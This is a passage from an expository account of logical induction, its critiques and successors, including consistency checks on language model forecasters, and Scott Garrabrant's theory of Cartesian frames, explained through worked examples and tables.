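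The reasoner also defers to her later self. Conditional on her pricing a sentence above 95 cents tomorrow, her credence in it today is at least about 95%, even if she thinks the sentence unlikely overall. Suppose instead that she priced "tomorrow's price will be above 95 cents" at 20 cents, but "the sentence is true and tomorrow's price will be above 95 cents" at only 10 cents. A trader could buy one share of the combined claim and sell 0.95 shares of the claim about the price, for a gain of 9 cents. If tomorrow's price is 95 cents or less, both claims are false and the trader keeps the 9 cents. If the price is higher, the trader sells a share of the sentence itself for more than 95 cents, which covers the debt on the price claim. The combined claim then pays whenever the sentence does, which covers the share just sold, so the trader still keeps at least 9 cents.

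She should not defer to tomorrow's price on every sentence. One exception is the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". Given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so she gives it a credence near 0. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, she gives it about 50%. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

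### How long the guarantees take

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that setting all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 still leaves a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so a logical inductor's prices could be worthless for the first million days.

The algorithm's limit on each trader's winnings hardly helps. The limit for the twentieth trader with a $5 budget is about $100 million, so that trader could gain 10 cents from each of about a billion underpriced theorems, and it may have to wait for a proof each time.

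No program can calculate in advance how long the reasoner will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 1 cent, and compute a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, trying smaller and smaller margins to find a later day on which the price was still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. Otherwise its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. This would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

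The paper gives no running time for the algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and candidate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal". They expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to approach their limits, but leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem.

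According to *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, reading a logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on gives a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The nth reading comes on day 2^(2ⁿ), when a polynomial-time trader has more time than an exponential-time trader would get on day n. Each reading is more informative, but it requires computing the prices for a very distant day.

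A user also cannot direct the algorithm's effort towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to get an answer sooner.

### Credences given something false

The reasoner's credence in A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1 because her early prices may be inconsistent. If B is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the deductive process with B added. She can therefore start with no axioms, condition on those of Peano arithmetic, and keep all the guarantees.

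If the process refutes B, the guarantee no longer constrains prices. Once the process with B added produces a contradiction, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could gain, so any prices meet the criterion. The ratio is also unstable. If "Fermat's last theorem is false" costs a hundredth of a cent, the combined claim could cost 90% or 10% of that, and the conditional credence would be the same percentage. Both claims are worthless in every plausible world, so traders have no reason to correct the ratio.

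In 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's credences conditional on a false statement are probably also reasonable while the disproof is still far off, but they have not proved this.

The gap matters for a program that chooses between two actions by estimating what would happen if it took each one. The program will take only one of them, and the record of its run proves which. The process can therefore refute the sentence "The program takes the other action", so an estimate conditional on that sentence has no guarantee. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that questions of this kind are central to designing robust decision-making algorithms.

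### One deductive process or all of them

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* objects to the criterion itself because a reasoner who used the limiting prices from the first day onward would not satisfy it.

To see why, take ten yes-or-no questions whose answers the process never restricts. They have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, exactly one of which is right. The prices of the combinations add up to $1, so at least one costs less than a tenth of a cent. A trader spends $1 on a different combination each day. Because prices never change, it can first sell the previous day's shares for the $1 it paid, so it never risks more than $1. But when it reaches the cheapest combination, it gets at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in some plausible world. Longer lists of questions raise this figure without limit, so the trader exploits the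 market.

The post concludes that the criterion is too strict, because even in the world where the trader gets rich, it is down $1 on most days and up only occasionally. One proposed remedy is to count a trader's gains only if they grow and stay large. However, a commenter sketched another trader that would defeat every fixed set of prices under that rule too.

In a later forum discussion, another researcher argued that the paper's criterion should have been stronger. The published criterion applies to one sequence of prices and one deductive process, so in principle someone could build answers about that process into the prices beforehand. The researcher preferred to define the criterion for a rule that sets prices from what the process has proved so far, and to require that the rule work for every process. The paper's algorithm already meets this requirement because it accepts any process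 as input.

The change would make the dispute about strictness matter less. For a single process, a weaker criterion could accept a reasoner that has the fixed final prices from the start and so learns nothing. A rule that must work for every process cannot rely on knowing those prices in advance. The researcher recalled an unpublished proof that any rule meeting the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one. The universal version would still set no deadline, since a rule that priced every sentence at 0 on day 23 for every process would satisfy it.

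## 2016 to 2026: who extended logical induction

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, so most people who took up the work borrowed the idea behind it, that a reasoner with limited time does well enough if no bettor with limited time can keep winning against her. Fewer people built on the algorithm or its theorems. *Forecasting using incomplete models* adapted the construction to sequence prediction, and some forum posts used one logical inductor to predict another or read an inductor's prices on widely spaced days.

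### Early reviews

In autumn 2016 MIRI staff said they were submitting the full paper to journals. The abridged version appeared in 2017 at the academic conference Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. For that audience, Garrabrant and colleagues organised the work around twelve properties that a reasoner without logical omniscience should have. Earlier writers had proposed many of these. Jaakko Hintikka, for example, had proposed that anyone who knows something should also know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues built the algorithm to meet two of the properties, and the other ten follow from those two.

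Mathematics blogs discussed the result within weeks. One sceptic pointed out that the bloggers were already close to MIRI, and bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker and MIRI's largest institutional critic, would review the institute more favourably next time.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It had organised reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best, but still found their technical quality hard to judge. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited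 about MIRI's technical work. By 2017 it had also made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

This is the strongest recorded outside praise for the paper, but it comes from one unnamed reviewer, and the funder did not explain what the reviewer admired. Most of the technical advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research, and it concluded only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

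*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a more specific criticism of logical induction, which it treats as a starting point for a theory of reasoning with limited computation. Garrabrant's theorems guarantee a minimum level of performance that a logical inductor will eventually reach. They do not set an upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do, or give a useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. A theory that did both could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments, so researchers would not have to run them.

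### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns credences but does not choose actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer argue that it cannot be made into an agent simply by giving it a utility function and having it take the action with the highest expected utility at market prices. They say this fails because the agent needs estimates for actions it does not take, and logical induction's guarantees do not cover those estimates. Adding some randomness to the agent's choices would solve the problem, but they did not want a theory that requires rational agents to randomise, so they built one that does not use probabilities.

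In their setting, an agent faces a new set of options each round, picks one, states how much reward it expects and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passed over. The agent takes advice from hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may ignore the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

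Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment, which varies from round to round, or a payment equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, and that no efficient rule predicts these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent always receives what this hypothesis promises, so it can't keep ignoring the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must end up at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The agent earns 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so it can't keep ignoring that one either. The same holds for any promise below 0.5.

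The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards in the long run, it must earn that much. To do so, it must take the sure payment when it is above 0.5 and the digit when the payment is lower, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The theory also handles offers that depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this offer and 0 if it chooses B. No agent could know everything about its own program and always take the better option, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take A, because the hypothesis "take A, expect 0.5" always predicts its payoff correctly and B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

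To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder collects the reward. Suppose the sure payment is always 0.6 and a hypothesis that recommends the digit promises 0.9. It outbids the others at first, but it pays 0.9 each time for a reward that averages 0.5, so it soon can't afford to win. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6 gets back exactly what it pays.

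Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so that none is permanently excluded. In one version, the ith hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, so the over-optimistic hypothesis can always accumulate enough for another attempt. But the allowances for all hypotheses together come to only about 1.6/n in round n, or 0.016 in round 100, so such attempts become rare.

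The auction takes much less computation than Garrabrant's market because it doesn't require a search for prices at which every order balances. If the hypotheses run in n² steps, the agent needs n² steps times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that some extra time is unavoidable in most cases of interest. Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so an agent that meets both conditions may bet absurdly on digits of pi for any finite number of rounds.

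Their last theorem concerns two such agents playing against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.7, mutual defection pays each 0.3, and a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. A player who always defects then gets at least 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives both more than 0.3, including one in which they almost always cooperate. This can happen because an agent judges the hypothesis "defect, expect 0.9" only by the rounds in which it tries defecting. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, the first agent earns only 0.3 and the hypothesis loses credibility.

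They consider this an advantage of the theory, since some standard learning rules always end in mutual defection. But the theorem is also consistent with agents earning barely more than 0.3 each, so it doesn't predict whether two agents will cooperate.

Lionel Levine suggests another use of logical induction in games in *Math for AI safety*. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate. Against an unfamiliar program, FairBot may not find a proof in the time it has, and a logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent will cooperate" in the meantime. Levine does not design such a player.

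Oesterheld and colleagues took the general approach of logical induction, a contest among efficient programs, but none of its theorems. They conjecture that one could build their agents from a logical inductor with some randomness added. They also ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent's estimates consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices are.

### Traders as scientific theories

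Demski, who worked on both theories, also argued in forum posts that logical induction should change how Bayesians think about belief. A logical inductor changes its credences by observing and also, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, by "thinking for longer periods of time", but it still trusts its later beliefs as a Bayesian would.

A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the reasoner might observe, whereas a trader, which plays the role of a hypothesis in logical induction, can bet on one subject and ignore the rest. A later forum essay on scientific method builds on this difference. Like traders, scientific theories cover only some subjects. The conservation of energy, for example, implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Theories are also seldom exactly true, so it is odd to ask for the probability that one is. The essay proposes that a trader's accumulated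 wealth could instead measure how close its theory is to the truth.

The essay argues that this has several problems. A trader earns nothing from facts the market already knows, although scientists give a new theory some credit for explaining old evidence. Some traders get rich without any theory, for instance by selling A and buying "A or B" whenever the second is cheaper. And if a good theory's money were split among ten slightly different versions of it, each would have a tenth of the wealth but be about as accurate as the original.

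A reader raised a deeper objection, about the algorithm itself. The trading firm's starting weights depend on the arbitrary order in which a program lists the traders. A trader's weight doesn't grow when it wins, and the steady buyer's didn't in the earlier market with two traders. The firm also has to run every trader on its list each day, however badly that trader has done. In the auction, a hypothesis without money can't influence the agent's choice, and the reader thought the essay's idea suited the theory behind the auction better.

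### Claims that neither proof nor observation can settle

A market in ordinary events needs a time to pay out. "Bob will die" can be confirmed but never refuted, and the reverse is true of "Bob is immortal". Both are still easy to trade. A share in the first can pay a dollar when Bob dies, and a share in the second can pay a dollar immediately, on condition that the holder returns it if he dies. Neither arrangement may work for a claim of the form "there is some x such that, for every y, ...", because no finite amount of checking may be enough to confirm or refute it.

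Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, designed a market for such claims after finding logical induction unsuitable. They object that logical induction relies on a particular set of axioms and provides no way to justify trusting them. They want that trust to be based on the money the axioms have made. They also say that logical induction ignores the structure of claims about "some" and "every" number, which makes it hard to extend to claims about the physical world.

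The complaint about structure is only partly right. Arithmetic proves that if 5 has a property then some number has it, so a logical inductor's prices come to reflect that implication. But the theory does not tie the price of "every number has the property" to the prices of the individual cases. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an example.

Judging such claims on day t as if the only numbers were those up to t can give the wrong answer forever. For example, the false claim that some number is at least as large as every number would come out true every day, because t is at least as large as every number up to t, so its share would always look like a winner. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can approach the right answer for all sentences once the language allows four alternating layers of "some" and "every".

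They solve this by having the two sides of a bet play a game that Hintikka devised. Someone who holds a share in "some x has the property" can exchange it for a share in "one of these numbers has the property", and she chooses the finite list of numbers. If the claim is about every y, the opponent chooses the list. In the example, the holder might list all the numbers up to 1,000. The opponent answers with 1,001, and the holder loses because no number on her list is that large.

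A share's price is then what traders will pay to play the game. Unlike in an ordinary prediction market, a trader who is sure that a suitable x exists but has no idea how to find it has no reason to bid the price up to her credence, because she would lose the game. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh relate this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that showing something exists requires being able to produce it. They keep the idea of a market whose participants are polynomial-time programs, and offer the rest of their framework as a competitor to logical induction.

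*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) makes their complaint about "some" and "every" look less serious. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and that a machine could use. Mercier and colleagues study a natural rule, named after Haim Gaifman, under which the probability of "some number has the property" is the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n numbers has it". They prove that for sentences of arithmetic this rule forces every truth to have probability 1 and every falsehood 0. No program can compute those values, even as the limit of a series of guesses. A logical inductor's daily prices are such a series, so it must break the rule.

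Without the rule, Mercier and colleagues can define consistent probabilities that a program approaches in the limit, and they prove that one can do no better. They still find this unsatisfying, because one can never tell from the program how close it has come. They end by saying that they don't know how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". A logical inductor is a reasonable candidate, though it has the same defect. They do not cite logical induction, which had appeared almost ten years earlier.

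### Dutch books against language models

Language models also give probabilities for logically related claims, and researchers have begun to look for bets that would exploit inconsistencies in those probabilities. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast real events. They defined a forecaster's inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. They measured this with ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

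OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed that check on more than half of the questions. Each failure was at least as serious as giving an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 60%.

Consistency could be a useful substitute for accuracy in judging forecasts when the outcome is years away. Paleka and colleagues compared it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. On questions from forecasting sites, inconsistency about conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with a worse Brier score. Failing to give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1 correlated at 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, so some consistency checks are poor guides to accuracy. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

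They also tried to repair a forecaster by replacing its answers with the ones a trader would have moved them to. For example, if it gave 50% to a question and 60% to a paraphrase, the repaired forecast would be about 55%. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. Passing a check doesn't make a forecaster accurate, since one that answers 50% to every question would pass the check on opposites.

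The connection with logical induction is indirect. Pallavi Sudhir was joint first author with Paleka, but the paper does not cite Garrabrant's work. The paper's test is closer to the original Dutch book than to the logical induction criterion, since the trader bets once and makes a sure profit.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) credits logical induction with the idea of limiting the trader, but it limits the number of claims in a bet rather than computing time. A trader at level 2 can combine a claim with its negation, or bet on the same claim phrased two ways, while one at level 3 can also test whether a model respects "if A then B". Checking every combination is computationally intractable, so Dragonevskiy proposes measuring a model's understanding by the level at which traders can no longer make a sure profit above some small amount.

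Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training produces such inconsistencies however large the model. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and that the first group writes in a formal style 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim 60% when someone asks formally and 40% when they ask casually. Each answer is a sensible estimate of how likely the author is to assert the claim. But a trader can sell a share in the claim at 60 cents and buy one at 40, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

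In experiments on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, traders could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Dragonevskiy trained models against a trader that looked for such bets. This cut the guaranteed profit from bets on negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with models whose answers carried no information. An extra penalty for bad calibration fixed that without making the models worse at their tasks. At the largest size, though, part of the improvement came from the model being almost certain of most of its answers. The training did not reduce factual errors, since a model can be consistently wrong.

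## 2018 to 2020: from beliefs to choices, and the theory of Cartesian frames

While Demski kept building on logical induction, Garrabrant moved away from it. The theory covers a reasoner's beliefs, but not what an agent is, where it ends and the rest of the world begins, or what its choices can affect.

In 2018 he and Demski published *Embedded Agency*, a series of forum posts that grouped the problems of embedded agents under four headings. Three, on decisions, world models and trust in a more capable successor, continued MIRI's 2014 agenda. The fourth, which the agenda did not list, was how an agent can stop its own parts from working against it. The series did not offer a replacement for the agent-environment model.

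Garrabrant also complained about the foundations of logical induction, whose definition takes the order of the days for granted. In June 2021, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan asked him how his views differed from Demski's. Garrabrant replied that Demski probably took logical induction more seriously than anyone else did, whereas he himself saw it as a theory built on top of time, and "I don't know what time is yet".

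Some problems in decision theory make that order hard to pin down. In Newcomb's problem, a being that predicts people perfectly offers a player two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds a large sum if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and almost nothing otherwise. The being fills the boxes before the player chooses, but the second box's contents depend on the choice, so in one sense the choice comes first. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant wrote that for several years much of his motivation had been to save the concept of time from causal loops like this one.

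### A table of choices

Cartesian frames were Garrabrant's first full attempt to replace the agent-environment model. He presented them in twelve forum posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of agent options, a set of environment options, and a function that maps each pair of options to a possible world. If the sets are finite, one can write the frame as a table in which the agent picks a row, the environment picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the resulting world.

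The name refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. Within a frame, the agent is as separate from its environment as AIXI is, but other frames can divide the same worlds differently. For example, one frame can treat a football team as the agent, with the opposing team in its environment. Another can treat a single player as the agent, so that the environment also includes the player's teammates.

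The definition includes no observations, actions or passage of time. Garrabrant wanted to derive these from the table. He starts with an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella and cannot see the weather.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world is a set of possible worlds. "The agent has an umbrella", for example, is the set of the two worlds in the top row. An agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. A property is controllable if the agent can do both. This agent controls two properties, having an umbrella and not having one. The agent can ensure "the agent has an umbrella or it is raining" by carrying the umbrella, but cannot prevent it, because that would also require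 dry weather, which the agent does not control.

Controllable properties play the role of an agent's outputs. In the agent-environment model, we must decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. In a frame, she controls both if she can make each happen or prevent it.

Observable properties play the role of inputs. An agent can observe a property if it can make any choice conditional on it. More exactly, for any two options a and b, the agent must have an option that leads to the same world as a whenever the resulting world has the property, and to the same world as b whenever it does not. To observe rain, the umbrella agent would need a row with "umbrella, rain" in the rain column and "no umbrella, sun" in the sun column, but there is no such row. The agent can observe only trivial properties, which are true in all worlds or in none.

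Now let the agent look out of the window first. Its options become policies, and there are four of them.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

For any two rows, the table now has a row that agrees with one of them in the rain column and the other in the sun column, so the agent can observe whether it rains. The agent also now controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. It can force a match by carrying the umbrella only in rain, or a mismatch by carrying it only in sun. One could treat "always carry" and "never carry" as the agent's basic choices and matching and mismatching as policies built out of them, or the reverse, because the frame is the same under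 both descriptions.

In Garrabrant's third version, the environment has one more option: a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, so the agent never gets to choose about the umbrella. This adds a column in which every entry is the same world, "meteor". Since every row now contains that world, the agent cannot prevent any property that holds in the meteor world or ensure any property that fails there. The agent therefore controls nothing, although it can still ensure "if no meteor strikes, the agent has an umbrella".

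The agent can observe the meteor, even though it never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. All its options lead to the same world in that case, so every option already does whatever the agent is supposed to do there.

| Agent | Non-trivial properties it controls | Non-trivial properties it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the weather | having an umbrella, having none | none |
| Can see the weather | having an umbrella, having none, matching the weather, mismatching it | rain, sun |
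| Can see the weather, but a meteor may strike | none | rain, sun, meteor, and combinations of these |

Garrabrant considered counting everything an agent can ensure as its output, so that the agent would still have some output even if the meteor might strike. He preferred controllable properties, partly because one can delete the meteor column. He calls this assuming that no meteor strikes, and it gives the agent back control of all four properties.

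The theory assumes that something can choose freely among its options and works out what follows, so a frame is not a test of whether that thing is an agent. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the posts for the Alignment Newsletter, illustrated the definitions with a deliberately unnatural example, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt.

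### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In all three versions, no property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant proved that this is true of every frame whose environment has at least one option.

Suppose an agent could both control and observe some property S. Because it controls S, it has an option a that makes S true and an option b that makes S false, whatever the environment does. Because it observes S, it also has an option c that acts like b if S is true and like a if S is false.

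Whatever option the environment takes, choosing c leads to a contradiction. If S is true in the resulting world, b would have produced the same world, but b makes S false. If S is false, a would have produced the same world, but a makes S true. Option c therefore cannot exist.

The rule defeats itself in the same way as the sentence that is true exactly when the market prices it below 50 cents. A logical inductor can settle on a price near 50 cents, but a frame has no intermediate values.

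The argument needs only one column that contains both a world with S and a world without it. As Garrabrant (2020) puts it in the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, every column must lie either entirely inside an observable property or entirely outside it. The environment alone therefore determines whether an observable property holds. But a property that the environment determines need not be observable. In the first umbrella table, the environment determines the weather, but the weather is not observable because the agent has no policies that depend on it.

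Two extreme frames show how control and observation trade off. A bystander with only one option, who cannot affect the weather or anybody's umbrella, observes everything and controls nothing. An agent that chooses both the weather and the umbrella, leaving the environment no choice, controls every property that holds in some but not all of the four worlds, and observes only trivialities. This is because "observe" here means only that the agent can make its choices depend on something. The bystander has no choices, so this is trivially true of it, whereas the all-powerful agent could falsify any fact it tried to react to.

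Garrabrant took the theorem as a hint about time. If an agent can react to a fact, the fact must not depend on what the agent does, so it is natural to place it before the facts the agent controls. In the second umbrella table, the weather comes before the decision about the umbrella.

This order need not match the order in time. Suppose a perfect predictor writes a note today about whether the agent will carry an umbrella tomorrow. The note matches the action in every possible world, so the agent controls what is on the note. By the theorem, it cannot also observe the note, even if the predictor leaves it in plain view. If the agent could read the note and react freely, it could do the opposite of what was predicted. In this frame the choice comes before the note, just as the player's choice in Newcomb's problem seems to come before the predictor fills the boxes.

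Game theorists can describe a game as a tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows, or as a table, which lists only complete strategies and their results. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with 12 coins offers a responder either 6 or 3 of them. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. She has four strategies: accept any offer, refuse any offer, accept only 6, or accept only 3. If each entry in the table records the offer and the reply, the table has the same structure as the second umbrella table, with the offer in place of the weather. The responder can observe the offer and control the reply, so the offer comes first. Garrabrant summed up much of his project as working out the tree from the table.

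He also compared it with the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose methods start with a list of variables and their joint probabilities and derive a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from cause to effect. Garrabrant wanted to start with only possible worlds and derive the variables too.

### The driver and the new road

Comparing two agents requires a way to match up their frames. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, uses the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The highway is always quick. The seaside road is quick unless it rains, and has a good view if the sun shines. She then discovers a country road that is as quick as the highway and has a good view in any weather. Each entry below stands for an outcome and shows how much she likes it.

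| Driver's option | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame is the table without the last row. A morphism from the old frame to the new one consists of two functions, g and h. The function g maps each of the old agent's options to an option of the new agent, and h maps each of the new environment's options to an option of the old environment. They must satisfy a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every option a of the old agent and every option f of the new environment, where · gives the world in the old table and ⋆ gives the world in the new one. In other words, translating the agent's option with g and using the new table must give the same world as translating the environment's option with h and using the old table.

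Here the functions send the seaside road to the seaside road, the highway to the highway and each kind of weather to itself. The seaside road in rain gives 1 in both tables, and the other five combinations also agree, so this is a morphism. There is no morphism from the new frame to the old one, because it would have to match the country road to an old option that gives a 6, and the old table has no 6.

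Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of one frame act in the environment of the other. If there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, the new agent can copy anything the old agent does, so it can ensure everything the old agent could. The function for the environment runs backward because agents also gain strength when their environments have fewer options. For example, a reliable forecast that rules out rain deletes the rain column. The original driver can already act in every kind of weather that remains, so there is a morphism from her frame to the one without rain.

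Garrabrant therefore reads a morphism as a sign that the second agent is at least as strong as the first, but he notes that this mixes two kinds of strength. Suppose a deal requires two people's signatures. One person's frame has two options, to sign or not, and her environment, the other person, has the same two. In a second frame, no deal is possible and nobody has a choice. There are morphisms in both directions between these frames. One exists because the person who can sign can imitate the powerless person by refusing to sign. The other exists because the powerless person's situation is the one the signer would face if the other party had promised not to sign. Each agent counts as at least as strong as the other, though only one of them could ever make a deal.

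### Coarse and fine descriptions

A table of worlds always leaves out some detail. Its worlds may record whether Amy had a sandwich for lunch but not the colour of her socks. In the theory, we can make a table less detailed by replacing each world with the coarser world it belongs to.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, somebody choosing a snack can ask for chocolate or not. There is always one kind of fruit, but there may not be chocolate.

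| Option | Oranges only | Apples only | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose she values each fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3, and only her enjoyment matters. With these numbers in the table, the two columns without chocolate become identical, and so do the two with it. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so one can merge each pair into one column.

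| Option | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The coarse worlds leave out the kind of fruit because it makes no difference to the decision. Going from coarse worlds back to detailed ones is harder, since a coarse world usually corresponds to several detailed ones. In the theory, the environment determines the detailed world for each coarse one.

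Garrabrant and colleagues hope these tools will help with a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, though they do not offer a solution. People make decisions using simplified descriptions of the world, and the best act in a simplified description may not be best in a more detailed one.

The level of detail also affects what an agent can observe. Garrabrant gives the example of an AI system that has to say whether a number is prime. It stays cool if it always says yes or always says no, but to make its answer depend on the number, it must compute, which heats it up. For the system to observe whether the number is prime, the definition requires an option that leads to the same world as "always say yes" when the number is prime, and to the same world as "always say no" when it is not. If the worlds include only the number and the answer, computing the answer is such an option, so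 the system can observe whether the number is prime. If they also include the system's temperature, it can't, because it would have to answer correctly while staying cool.

This result is awkward because looking at anything leaves some physical trace in the observer. In a description detailed enough to include such traces, an ordinary agent would observe very little. Garrabrant accepts this and treats observation as relative to a level of description.

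### An agent after a commitment, a player on a team

The agent-environment model cannot represent an agent inside another agent, and game theory normally treats its players as separate. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, where a personal assistant might be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department.

The theory has two kinds of subagent. Suppose the driver who knows about the country road promises not to take it. Her options shrink to the seaside road and the highway, which gives her old frame. Garrabrant calls the driver after the promise an additive subagent of the driver before it, because adding options is enough to get the earlier driver back.

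A player on a team is a different kind of subagent, which Garrabrant calls multiplicative because each choice by the team combines a choice by every member. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a button. Together they control whether anybody presses it. Alice alone can ensure that somebody does, by pressing it herself, but she cannot prevent it, because Bob is part of her environment and might press it.

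Alice's and Bob's frames are not enough to reconstruct the team's frame. Each shows an environment that might press the button, but not whether a third person could also press it. If the worlds record who pressed the button, instead of only whether somebody did, the two frames determine the team's frame exactly.

One definition covers both kinds of subagent. It uses a table whose rows are the subagent's options and whose entries are the larger agent's options. For Alice, the columns are Bob's choices, and the entries show whether the team presses the button. For the driver who has made a promise, there is only one column, and the entries are the roads she can still take. The subagent's own frame has the same rows, but each of its columns pairs a column of the table with a possible state of the larger agent's environment. The outcome is found by looking up the table entry in the larger agent's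 frame, under that state.

The two kinds account for every case, because Garrabrant proved that any subagent relation consists of a commitment followed by membership of a team. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), the ninth post, he describes a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Choosing football is a commitment by the group, and Alice the football player is then one member of the committed group. Her options and environment differ from those of Alice the baseball player, so the theory gives them separate frames.

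### Externalizing a choice

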